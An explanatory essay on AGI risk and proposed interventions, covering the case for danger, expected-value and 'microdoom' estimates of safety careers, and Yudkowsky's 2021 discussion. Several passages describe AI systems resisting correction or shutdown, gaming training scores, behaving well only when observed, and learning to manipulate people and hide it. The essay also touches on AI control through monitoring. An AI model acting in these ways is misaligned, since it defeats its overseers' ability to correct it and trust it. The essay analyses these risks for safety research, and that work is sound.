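# Interventions on the AGI problem: what has been proposed, how their expected value is reckoned, and whether they are worth pursuing

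## The problem and the kinds of intervention proposed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. Some AI researchers, including a number at those companies, think AGI could end human control of the world or kill everyone. They and others have proposed responses that include technical research, an international halt to AGI development, and cloning exceptional scientists. An intervention is any deliberate action meant to improve the outcome of advanced AI.

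Definitions of AGI vary. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a looser one, which requires automated systems to outperform humans on most tasks rather than nearly all. The difference matters because the most serious fears concern systems that can do without people, which excludes a system that still needs them for a tenth of the work.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A capable system is not necessarily aligned. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems and then struggling to work out what the user wanted.

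An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Either can occur without the other. A dictator who used perfectly obedient AI to make his rule permanent would cause a catastrophe without an AI takeover, and AI systems that took over but then treated people well might not cause a catastrophe. People disagree about which futures count as catastrophes. In *The Crux List*, a catalogue of disputed questions about AGI, thezvi mentions a Twitter thread in which readers disagreed strongly about most of 20 concrete futures. Two people can therefore expect the same events and still report different probabilities of catastrophe. He suggests asking how much each future is worth relative to the others, which is harder to answer but avoids this problem.

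### AI in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The most striking result of the month came from a research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, which helped Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People do not yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude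 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked the code successfully, but his 265-page draft guide for readers still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. AI also does a growing share of AI development. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Company figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* show that Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) overtook its human staff in hours worked in March 2026, though the agents spend about 80 per cent of a session waiting for a person to respond. People remain in charge of the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown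 Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the research, but cites an outside finding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

### The argument for danger

Some researchers expect AGI to be dangerous unless someone takes special steps to make it safe.

1. Companies will build AI systems more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, science and strategy included.
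2. By default, these systems will have some aims that their makers did not intend.
3. A system with such aims will resist correction and gather money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any aim.
4. If such systems come into conflict with humanity, they will win.
5. Their victory will be permanent, and will leave little of what people value.

The expectation that models will have unintended aims comes from how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results that score well, so it learns to produce whatever scores well. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains that if the score misses part of what researchers want, a model can do well on the test without behaving as they expected. The article also reports interviews by the news site Axios in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe some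 unreleased models as more capable than earlier ones and harder to control, though these accounts aren't backed by published data.

A sufficiently capable program could resist correction without malice. If its task is to make money, it has a reason to stay on, because it makes none after someone switches it off. Those who fear AGI argue that it could win a conflict with humans because of its speed, the ease of copying it and the weapons it might invent. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, expects the systems that emerge from an unchecked feedback loop to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Humans would get no second attempt after such a defeat, which is why Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* calls loss of control a mistake "that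 can only be made once".

The feedback loop Cotra describes is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company had not reached that point when it published the piece in June 2026 and does not regard it as inevitable. If AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of it. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next.

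There is now some evidence about the early stages of such a loop. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and thezvi reproduces their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researchers think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and their estimate covers only well-specified tasks. They saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but warned that they might have missed one. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s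 No Time*, thezvi reports that many forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines (their probability distributions over when AGI will arrive).

A faster pace is not yet a danger in itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, and the argument is about later models.

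### Why others are not persuaded

Critics object for different reasons. In *The Crux List*, thezvi gave up looking for one compact central disagreement and instead listed many separate ones, spread over every step of the argument.

Some people deny that AGI is a coherent idea, because they think intelligence is a bundle of separate skills and not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Others accept the idea but think AGI is many decades away. The Riemann proof makes such a long delay less plausible, though perhaps by less than it first appears, because mathematics in Lean can be checked automatically. Much intellectual work, such as running a ministry or choosing a research programme, has no such check.

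Others expect alignment to come largely by default. They argue that developers already train models on human writing and feedback, and that firms have a strong incentive to fix bad behaviour as it appears because customers abandon products that misbehave. The usual reply is that this process removes the faults people notice, but gives much weaker assurance about a system that behaves well only while it knows it is being observed.

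There are also doubts about how much power intelligence gives. Some studies, whose findings are disputed, suggest that beyond a modest level, cleverer people do not earn more or live better. An AGI would also need electricity and hardware, possibly from a handful of cloud companies that a government could order to cut it off, and other AI systems still under human control could help hunt it down. Perhaps property rights and the rule of law would protect people even when they were no longer the most capable party. thezvi lists all of these possibilities, but asks whether anyone would shut down an AGI on which the economy had come to depend, and how well property rights have served populations that had no other power. The situation has no close precedent, so neither question has an answer that a committed optimist or pessimist would have to accept.

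The argument's conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 33 per cent chance of disaster. At 50 per cent each, the result is 3 per cent. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a tenfold difference in the estimated chance of disaster. Neither figure includes catastrophes that people might cause with obedient AI.

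### What the interventions act on

Most proposals try to break this chain somewhere, and it is convenient to sort them by what they act on.

Alignment research works on the AI system itself. Researchers build tests for misaligned behaviour, study the inner workings of models to predict when they are honest, and look for training methods that give models the intended aims. Researchers in a related field, AI control, consider the possibility that alignment has failed and study how people could still catch a misaligned system, for instance by having many weaker models monitor a stronger one.

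Other proposals focus on the developers. The reasoning is that if somebody is going to build AGI, it should be somebody careful, so people worried about AI should found or join a frontier company (one that develops the most capable models). But a careful company that has to keep up with its rivals can add to the speed it warns about. Anthropic is the obvious example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to capability thresholds, one of which is AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. Rodriguez reports that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes that the company has already crossed this threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down while METR was still working on its assessment.

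Some proposals aim to slow or halt AI development, ranging from one company postponing a training run to a treaty that binds the United States and China. Most of the value of the extra time depends on what other people do with it, because time alone does not align AI systems. A slowdown also requires a way to check that nobody is cheating, so independent testing of models and tracking of AI chips belong partly in this category and partly with measures aimed at developers.

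Other interventions aim to increase the number or ability of people addressing the problem. Training programmes add researchers, and public persuasion leads more voters and officials to take the risk seriously. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time to reduce the risks, while more than 100,000 work to speed up advanced AI. The most unusual idea in this group is to raise human intelligence through embryo selection, gene editing or cloning, in the hope that more gifted people would solve what present researchers cannot. A child born in 2027 will not be doing research before the 2040s, so this plan only makes sense to someone who expects AGI to arrive late or expects a long halt in its development.

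The last group of interventions would limit the harm if things go wrong. Pandemic defence is the main example, because AI could make it easier to design a deadly virus. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and flag anything that is growing exponentially, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and clean the air in buildings. These measures would be useful against natural diseases even if every fear about AGI proved mistaken. They would be less useful against a hostile AGI, which could look for another weapon. Computer security also belongs in this group. Todd, whose own list of priorities spans several of these groups, doubts that AI companies can keep out a determined national adversary, but thinks better security would leave fewer actors able to steal a model and slow down those who still could.

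### Expected value, and the difference one person makes

To compare an embryo-selection programme with an arms-control treaty one needs a common measure, and defenders of these interventions mostly use expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. A clinic will certainly save 60 lives. A safety programme has a 1 per cent chance of preventing an industrial accident that would kill 10,000 people, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is

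0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100 lives,

so the foundation should prefer it to the clinic, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Now add a 0.5 per cent chance that the safety programme causes an accident of the same size that would not otherwise have happened. That subtracts 50 lives, the total falls to 50, and the clinic is the better choice. Half a percentage point, which nobody could hope to measure, has reversed the decision. The difficulty is a live one for AGI, where in Todd's view every intervention "could easily make things worse rather than better".

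An individual cannot work out from a total of this kind how much she would add. If 200 people work on the safety programme, and we ignore the risk of backfiring, its 100 expected lives average half a life per person. But the marginal impact, the difference made by one more person or dollar, may be very different from the average. The next recruit might add a tenth of a life if the first 200 took all the promising tasks, or twenty lives if she is the one engineer who can make their device work. Neglected fields attract people who reason this way because promising tasks are more likely to be still open there.

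An intervention's value also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the engineer would save two expected lives a year in her new job, and the runner-up would have saved one and a half. Her taking the job is then worth half a life a year, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere, minus whatever good the engineer would have done in her old job. In research, somebody else would eventually have made most discoveries, so the gain is usually that they come sooner. Developing an alignment technique in 2027 instead of 2029 could be decisive if AGI comes in 2028, but may hardly matter if it comes in 2045. The value of a safety-minded company is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

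## How the expected value of an intervention is estimated

People who estimate the value of working on AGI safety mostly multiply four numbers:

value of one more person = P × S × M × V

P is the probability of catastrophe without the effort. S is the share of that probability that the whole effort could remove, M is the share of that reduction that one more person (or, for a donation, one more dollar) would contribute, and V is the value of what would be lost.

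Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent and that alignment researchers could together remove a fifth of it, or 2 percentage points. If one more researcher contributes a ten-thousandth of that reduction, she lowers the probability by two in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, she saves 16,000 of them in expectation. The estimate is the product of four numbers, so an error in any of them changes it proportionally. For example, someone who thinks researchers could remove only 2 per cent of the risk, instead of 20, would estimate 1,600 lives. A high probability of catastrophe is not enough to make the work worthwhile, because a researcher who is 90 per cent sure of disaster but can do nothing about it has an expected impact of zero.

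### Which of the four numbers have evidence behind them

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) collects several of the many published figures for P. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 80 experts gave 3 per cent. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean about 9. In 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25 per cent.

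The highest of these figures is about 65 times the lowest, partly because the lowest covers only extinction. Even the superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* gives their figure for nuclear war as 0.074 per cent, a fifth of their figure for AI. All these figures are opinions, because there are no past AGIs from which to compute a frequency. The forecasters also allowed for whatever safety work they expected, so their figures understate the risk without that work, which is what belongs in the formula.

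S has almost no data behind it. The economist Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, arrives at a similar product with three factors: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a life. He supposes that 1 per cent more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01 per cent of its size, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption. This gives

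0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so he concludes that society should probably spend at least 1.8 per cent of its income on the problem. The 180 rests on official figures, since US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and annual consumption per person is about $56,000. He offers the effectiveness figure only as plausible.

The difference in evidence is clearest when Jones tests how much his answer depends on his assumptions. He lets the value of life vary between half and one and a half times the official figure. But he lets two other assumptions take almost any possible value. The share of the risk that money could ever remove ranges from none to all, and spending a full year's national income removes between 0 and 99 per cent of that share.

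A more detailed model has the same difficulty. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Gan presents these results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimated probabilities. In both cases the extra safety work removes a little under half of the cumulative hazard, the danger added up month by month, but the probability falls by 24 percentage points in the first case and only 11 in the second. Anyone who gives a risk reduction in percentage points should therefore also give the starting risk.

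M looks easier to estimate, because one can count people. Hazem uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, with technical staff growing by about 21 per cent a year. Todd puts the total higher, in the thousands, and there is no agreed definition of who belongs to the field. But even an exact count would not show how much the next person adds.

As for V, there is reasonable evidence about what it costs to save a life today. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save one for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. Whether and how to count future generations is a separate dispute, and the answer can change V by many orders of magnitude.

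These gaps in the evidence already existed when the Global Priorities Project proposed an early model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety. The Project expected that estimating the model's parameters would be a major part of the work.

### Microdooms

Some people avoid the dispute over V by reporting only P × S × M, which they measure in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. People who disagree about how many humans will ever live can still use this unit to compare programmes. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, which is worth $40 million at $5,000 a life.

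Safety engineers routinely deal with one-in-a-million probabilities, though they may sound negligible. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of engine failure, which causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Most people still think pilots are right to train for it.

A simple model gives the number of microdooms that one career averts. It starts with a field of 350 people, and supposes that a field of the ideal size, 100,000 people, would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in total. The probability therefore has to be above 20 per cent to begin with. Returns diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, here about 1.2 points. With n people at work, the total reduction is

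R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000),

and the next person adds approximately

0.20 / (n × ln(100,000)).

For n = 350, this is 0.20 / (350 × 11.51) = 0.0000496, or about 49.6 microdooms. By the conversion above, such a career is worth about $2 billion. For n = 3,000, which is closer to the field's present size if Todd is right, the result is about 6 microdooms.

| People in the field | Total reduction (percentage points) | Average per person (microdooms) | Added by the next person (microdooms) |
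|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 | 291 | 49.6 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 | 111 | 15.8 |
| 3,000 | 13.9 | 46 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | 16 | 1.7 |

It isn't clear which row a newcomer should use. If the size of the field when AGI arrives is what matters, she should use a later row than the present one, because she will be one of many by then. If early work shapes what everyone else does, an earlier row may be more accurate. A few founders of a research area can save later recruits from spending years on the wrong problem, and later recruits can't do this retroactively.

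The result is less sensitive to the ideal size. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the 351st person's contribution only from about 50 microdooms to 35. The interpretation of the 20 points matters more. The formula counts them from the first researcher onwards, which implies that the first 350 people have already achieved more than half of everything the field can ever do. Someone who doubts this could assume instead that all 20 points lie ahead, between 350 people and 100,000, in which case the next person averts 101 microdooms. Nobody has measured the 20 points, and if the true figure is 2, every entry in the last three columns falls by a factor of ten.

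A linear version assumes that every recruit contributes equally, and so ignores diminishing returns. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 recruits averts about 10 microdooms.

### Averages used in place of margins

These models treat all researchers as equally good, which they plainly aren't. One calculation instead uses a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large values make up most of the total. If 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and 10% of them account for 90% of the effect, then the researcher at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms, the median researcher 31, and the one at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is 286, so more than 90% of the researchers fall below it.

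Someone choosing a career may not know where she would fall in the field. She could treat herself as a random draw from it and use the mean instead of the median. That would be right if newcomers resembled the people already there, but the most gifted people may have joined first. The 286 is also an average, calculated by dividing the 10 points by 350, and in the logarithmic model the average at that size is nearly six times what the next person adds.

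The same division appears in a rough estimate from 2026 that counts years of life. In its low case, people now alive have about 40 years left each and extinction comes in 30 years, which leaves 83 billion life-years to save. Twenty years of research have a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 per cent. The expected saving is 8.3 million life-years, or 830 for each of 10,000 researchers, which is roughly one life per year of work. In the median case, 500 billion life-years are at stake, and five years of research have a 50 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 5 per cent. The expected saving is then 5 million life-years for each of 2,500 researchers.

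The median answer is about 6,000 times the low one. The larger stake accounts for a factor of 6, the smaller field for a factor of 4, and the guess about how much research helps for the remaining factor of 250. The calculation has no separate figure for P. If "5 per cent" means 5 percentage points, P is already included, but if it means a twentieth of a 10 per cent risk, the median answer is ten times too high.

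Both cases give averages because they divide a total by a headcount. With logarithmic returns, the next researcher adds the average divided by ln(n). In the median case, that is 5 million divided by 7.8, or about 640,000 life-years. This is still a very large amount of good for one career, so the correction alone would change few people's minds. The correction can also raise the estimate if the newcomer has a skill that everyone else lacked.

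Hazem was a first-year university student deciding between AI safety and earning money to give away. He therefore asked how much he would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as an early-career safety researcher, and chose inputs that he thought would satisfy a sceptic:

- The probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 per cent.
- Each doubling of the field's cumulative research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk.
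- A student graduating in 2029 has 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. Because junior researchers produce less, these count as 1.7 full researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
- Only 30 per cent of her contribution counts, since somebody else might have done the same work.
- About 90 billion people are at stake. This includes future generations, but allows each a 2 per cent chance of dying out for reasons unrelated to AI.

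At $4,000 per life saved, the career is worth $13.6 million. A donor would have to give about $5.1 million a year to match it. The donations would total more than $13.6 million over the career because Hazem discounts giving to present-day health charities. A child saved from malaria in 2030 gains little if AI kills everyone a few years later, and might have survived anyway if AI wipes out malaria.

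The $13.6 million corresponds to 3,400 lives out of 90 billion, or about 0.04 microdooms, which is less than a thousandth of the 49 microdooms above. An estimate with a very small P can therefore look very cautious and still be large because of V.

Using the fraction 1.7/15,000 again values the newcomer's work at the field's average. The published total implies that the field as a whole would remove about 15 per cent of the risk, which would take roughly three doublings. But the next 1.7 researcher-years come after those doublings, when returns are lower. At 5 per cent per doubling, they would be worth about half the average, or $7 million.

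In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety told Hazem that the group's estimate was 25 per cent, not the 0.75 per cent he had attributed to it. Hazem couldn't work out where his number had come from, and warned that other inputs were probably wrong too. He now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Changing that input to 25 per cent would raise the result to about $170 million a year, while using the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent lowers it to $2.5 million. He also reports $1 million if a doubling removes only 3 per cent of the risk, but multiplying the inputs gives about $3 million, or $1.5 million if the superforecasters' figure is also used.

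He says his least certain parameter is the 5 per cent per doubling, which he took from a comment on an internet forum. His calculation leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm, which Michael Dickens, a commenter, considered its biggest omission.

### When disaster needs several conditions

So far S, the share of the risk that an effort could remove, has been a single number. It can be broken down by asking what has to happen before a disaster occurs. *Every point of intervention*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people trying to prevent an AGI disaster should act on everything that contributes to it, including events, research groups, funders and ideas, instead of looking for the single most important factor.

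The arithmetic is simplest with three independent conditions, all of which must hold. Perhaps a company has to build AGI, the AGI has to have aims that nobody intended, and people have to fail to stop it. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of disaster is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Lowering the probability of one condition to 0.8 reduces the probability that all three hold from 0.729 to 0.648. Lowering two gives 0.576, and lowering all three gives 0.512. Three modest successes therefore remove almost 22 percentage points, although each condition is still more likely than not to hold. The first success removes 8.1 points, the second 7.2 and the third 6.4. The reductions get slightly smaller because preventing one condition helps only when the others would have held.

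This matters if small reductions are much easier to achieve than large ones, and *Every point of intervention* gives a reason to think they often are. A condition can usually come about in several ways. For example, a research group can get money from any of several funders, and other groups may make the same discovery. Persuading one funder to withdraw makes the discovery a little less likely, but persuading all of them may be impossible. So it can be better to make easy reductions at many points than to spend everything on eliminating one condition. The post recommends that capable newcomers consider starting neglected projects before joining established ones, but doesn't claim that the argument shows which projects to choose.

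Equal reductions in the conditions' probabilities are equally valuable only if the conditions are about equally likely. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, giving disaster a probability of 0.243. Cutting the unlikely condition's probability by 0.1 lowers the probability of disaster by 8.1 percentage points, while the same cut to one of the likely conditions lowers it by only 2.7. However, it may be harder to cut 0.3 to 0.2 than to cut 0.9 to 0.8.

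The conditions may also be correlated. Suppose that a race between companies occurs with probability 0.9 and causes all three conditions, and that none of them holds without it. Each condition still has a probability of 0.9, but the probability of disaster is now also 0.9, rather than the 0.729 it would be if the conditions were independent. Suppose also that three measures each prevent one condition in a tenth of all cases. If they work in different cases, the probability of disaster falls to 0.6. If they all work in the same cases, perhaps because each depends on the same government being willing to act, it falls only to 0.8, and the second and third measures achieve nothing. Multiplying the three reductions as if they were independent would give the wrong estimate either way.

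*Every point of intervention* treats such correlations as clues to a common cause. If efforts to win over governments and efforts to win over researchers tend to fail together, the reason may be, for example, that the danger doesn't feel real to either group, and one could work on that directly. The post also warns against multiplying a list of probabilities to show that disaster is unlikely. Five conditions at 0.9 give 0.59 only if each 0.9 assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

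The argument weakens when there are many separate routes to disaster. Take two independent routes, each with its own three conditions at 0.9. The chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.729)² = 0.927.

Lowering the probability of one condition on one route to 0.8 now reduces the total only to 0.905. This is a drop of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 8.1 when there was one route, because the other route will probably lead to disaster anyway. The same applies when someone persuades one company to stop while an equally reckless rival carries on.

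If the separate routes to catastrophe are all fairly unlikely, closing one loses less of its benefit, because another is less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 6 per cent from losing control of an AGI and about 12 per cent from all AGI-related causes. On those figures, solving the control problem completely would cut the total risk by about 6 points, nearly the full probability of a loss-of-control catastrophe, but leave about half of that risk in place.

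When there are several likely routes to disaster, the best conditions to target are the ones the routes share. Suppose the two routes above share one condition and each has two of its own, all with a probability of 0.9. The probability of disaster is then 0.868. Lowering a condition that belongs to only one route from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces that probability by 1.5 percentage points, while lowering the shared condition by the same amount reduces it by 9.6. Access to large numbers of AI chips may be a shared condition, since any company that wanted to build AGI would probably need them.

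## Choosing what to do when failure looks likely

Since at least 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky has thought disaster very likely and has known of no effort that would probably prevent it. In the formula P × S × M × V, his P is high and his S is close to zero. He was one of the first people to write about the dangers of AGI, and he helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies them. In early September 2021 he opened an online chat room to invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous even to him, and took questions about what to do. MIRI published an edited transcript that November.

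One guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on, and he said he didn't know. The guests then made proposals, and he explained what he thought was wrong with each.

### Why Yudkowsky saw no way to win

Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he expected other groups to become able to build AGI within three months to two years of the first, and he thought aligning an AGI well enough to trust it with anything important would take longer. The leader could decline to run its system at full power, but a less careful group would soon have one too. He saw no way for a few careful companies, or even several governments unwilling to start a nuclear war, to stop everybody else.

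In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds AGI first and holds back from increasing its power. Anthropic follows and perhaps holds back as well. Within two years the technology reaches Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that have stolen one another's code, and somebody increases the system's power. A guest said this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that well organised, but that at any level of cooperation he could imagine on Earth, the missing piece was technical. Another guest pointed out that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky agreed in a sense, but thought many people would happily build one because they didn't expect it to be dangerous.

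Yudkowsky set out the same case more fully in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He estimates that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. If the strongest groups all hold back, they postpone this deadline, but it remains unless progress in computer hardware and software stops everywhere. Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to having only one attempt, which he calls the "first critical try". He would expect people to solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept an AGI that carried out a decisive task and had a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people.

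The later cluster of flagship releases in November 2026 supports the claim about rivals. It suggests that two years is an overestimate of the lead, although a company may keep a better model to itself. There is no comparable evidence about how long alignment takes, because nobody has done it.

Zvi Mowshowitz reread the transcript soon after it appeared and broke Yudkowsky's position into 42 claims. He agreed with 37 of them without giving weight to Yudkowsky's opinion. He had the same doubt about three of the other five, because he was unsure whether methods like those of 2021 would be enough to produce AGI. Progress in 2026 has weakened that doubt. But many of the claims follow from a few others, so his agreements amount to fewer than 37 independent pieces of evidence, and the hopeless conclusion depends mainly on the two lengths of time.

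Mowshowitz also consulted Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, whose corrections mostly made the picture less bleak. In the chat Yudkowsky had said that people were waiting for a "miracle" in alignment. Bensinger explained that he meant a surprising technical advance, not one of negligible probability. He also stated the claim about time more exactly. A responsible project that hurried where it could, and kept its chance of success above 25 per cent, would need 50 per cent longer than a reckless one or two years longer, whichever was less. If the reckless project takes six months, the careful one needs three more months, and if it takes four years or longer, the careful one needs two more years. A two-year lead would therefore always be enough, and a three-month lead would sometimes do. So the race is winnable once somebody has made the technical advance, and most of the hopelessness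 comes from not having it.

*Re: Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion With Eliezer*, a reply to Mowshowitz, is far more optimistic. It expects AGI designs to be quirky and diverse, which leaves many possible futures open. Yudkowsky himself was wrong about designs in at least one respect. He expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, than like the language model GPT-3, which he thought did not improve in the right way with more computing power. The systems now closest to AGI are language models, though developers also train them by reinforcement, as DeepMind did with MuZero. Diversity is only partly reassuring because, although some designs might be easy to align, on Yudkowsky's premises one dangerous design in careless hands is enough to cause a catastrophe.

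### The guests' proposals

Yudkowsky mainly asked for secrecy. He saw the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up when they publish for status and higher pay. Rivals learn from an announcement that something is possible and from a paper how to do it, and releasing the code or the trained model saves them the work. He wanted DeepMind and others to let small, vetted teams keep their results secret, even from the rest of the company, and to promote these researchers anyway. If a company waits until AGI is obviously close to start keeping secrets, its rivals will already have nearly everything they need, and he expected any secret known to 150 employees to leak. One guest thought such a team was feasible, because five trustworthy researchers should not be hard to find and money would buy the computing power. Yudkowsky was interested, but said he had only "a few stupid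 ideas" for it to try.

The proposal would therefore mostly protect a lead for someone who later had a better idea. It would also make outside supervision harder, as Anthropic's redactions made METR's assessment harder.

A guest asked whether to work on alignment or on slowing the next competitor. Yudkowsky doubted anyone could slow a competitor by more than a couple of years, even if all went well. National security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code was as bad as launching a full nuclear attack, and companies that already had AGI might agree not to race. He asked people to talk to him before trying any of this, because he could easily imagine it backfiring. He also thought no delay would save anyone without progress on alignment.

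Another guest suggested frightening the public to make every AGI project harder. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or even two years would be used for. He predicted that officials would use the fear to argue for building AGI before another country did. Someone replied that public hostility had surely slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky agreed that the public had been hostile, but said this had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the research abroad.

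The genetics example shows that public fear can slow a technology, but that nobody can direct the fear precisely. Indiscriminate fear ruins a plan in which one careful company builds AGI, but it suits a plan to stop everyone from building it. In 2021 Yudkowsky saw no workable plan to stop everyone, though MIRI later expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

The next proposal was to gain time by using AI only for well-specified tasks. People would limit what the system could do and approve a step only if they understood why it was good, even when stranger steps seemed to give better results. The guest who suggested this admitted it would not work for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, but hoped it would let researchers study weaker systems safely. Yudkowsky objected that an AI whose every step people can check is too weak to stop anyone else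 from building a dangerous one. His usual example of a strong enough system is one that designs nanosystems, machines built molecule by molecule. No human can read a DNA sequence and reliably tell what such a machine will do. He considered it settled that nanosystems are feasible, while Mowshowitz thought it probable but felt he didn't know enough to judge for himself.

Perhaps people could check more if they had AI assistants. A guest suggested that they would only need to check the argument that a design was safe, rather than invent the design or the proof themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could write false arguments good enough to convince them, so they would have to trust it before reading them. The guest replied that the plan did not start with a superintelligence. Engineers would develop the design as they would without AI, automate the steps they knew how to check,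 and use the results to automate the next ones.

Yudkowsky then changed his objection from trust to speed. He guessed that this route would take 50 more years of ordinary research than the easy one, and that China would end the world with code stolen from DeepMind long before then. He also expected that training a fast system to imitate a slow, careful process would introduce errors. The objection about speed is empirical, and it fails if AI makes careful research fast enough.

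The guests and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether good behaviour learned in training would last. One guest expected designers to notice and correct manipulative tendencies while a system was still weak. Yudkowsky compared this to training a young AGI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. Once it became much more capable, its general grasp of arithmetic would probably override the exception. He argued that developers could likewise penalise every manipulation they detected and still leave the system with a general ability to plan and to predict people. A more capable version would use this ability to work out that it is useful to manipulate people and to hide doing so. The guest thought that any system good enough to be useful would already need deeper corrections. Neither cited an experiment that could settle the matter.

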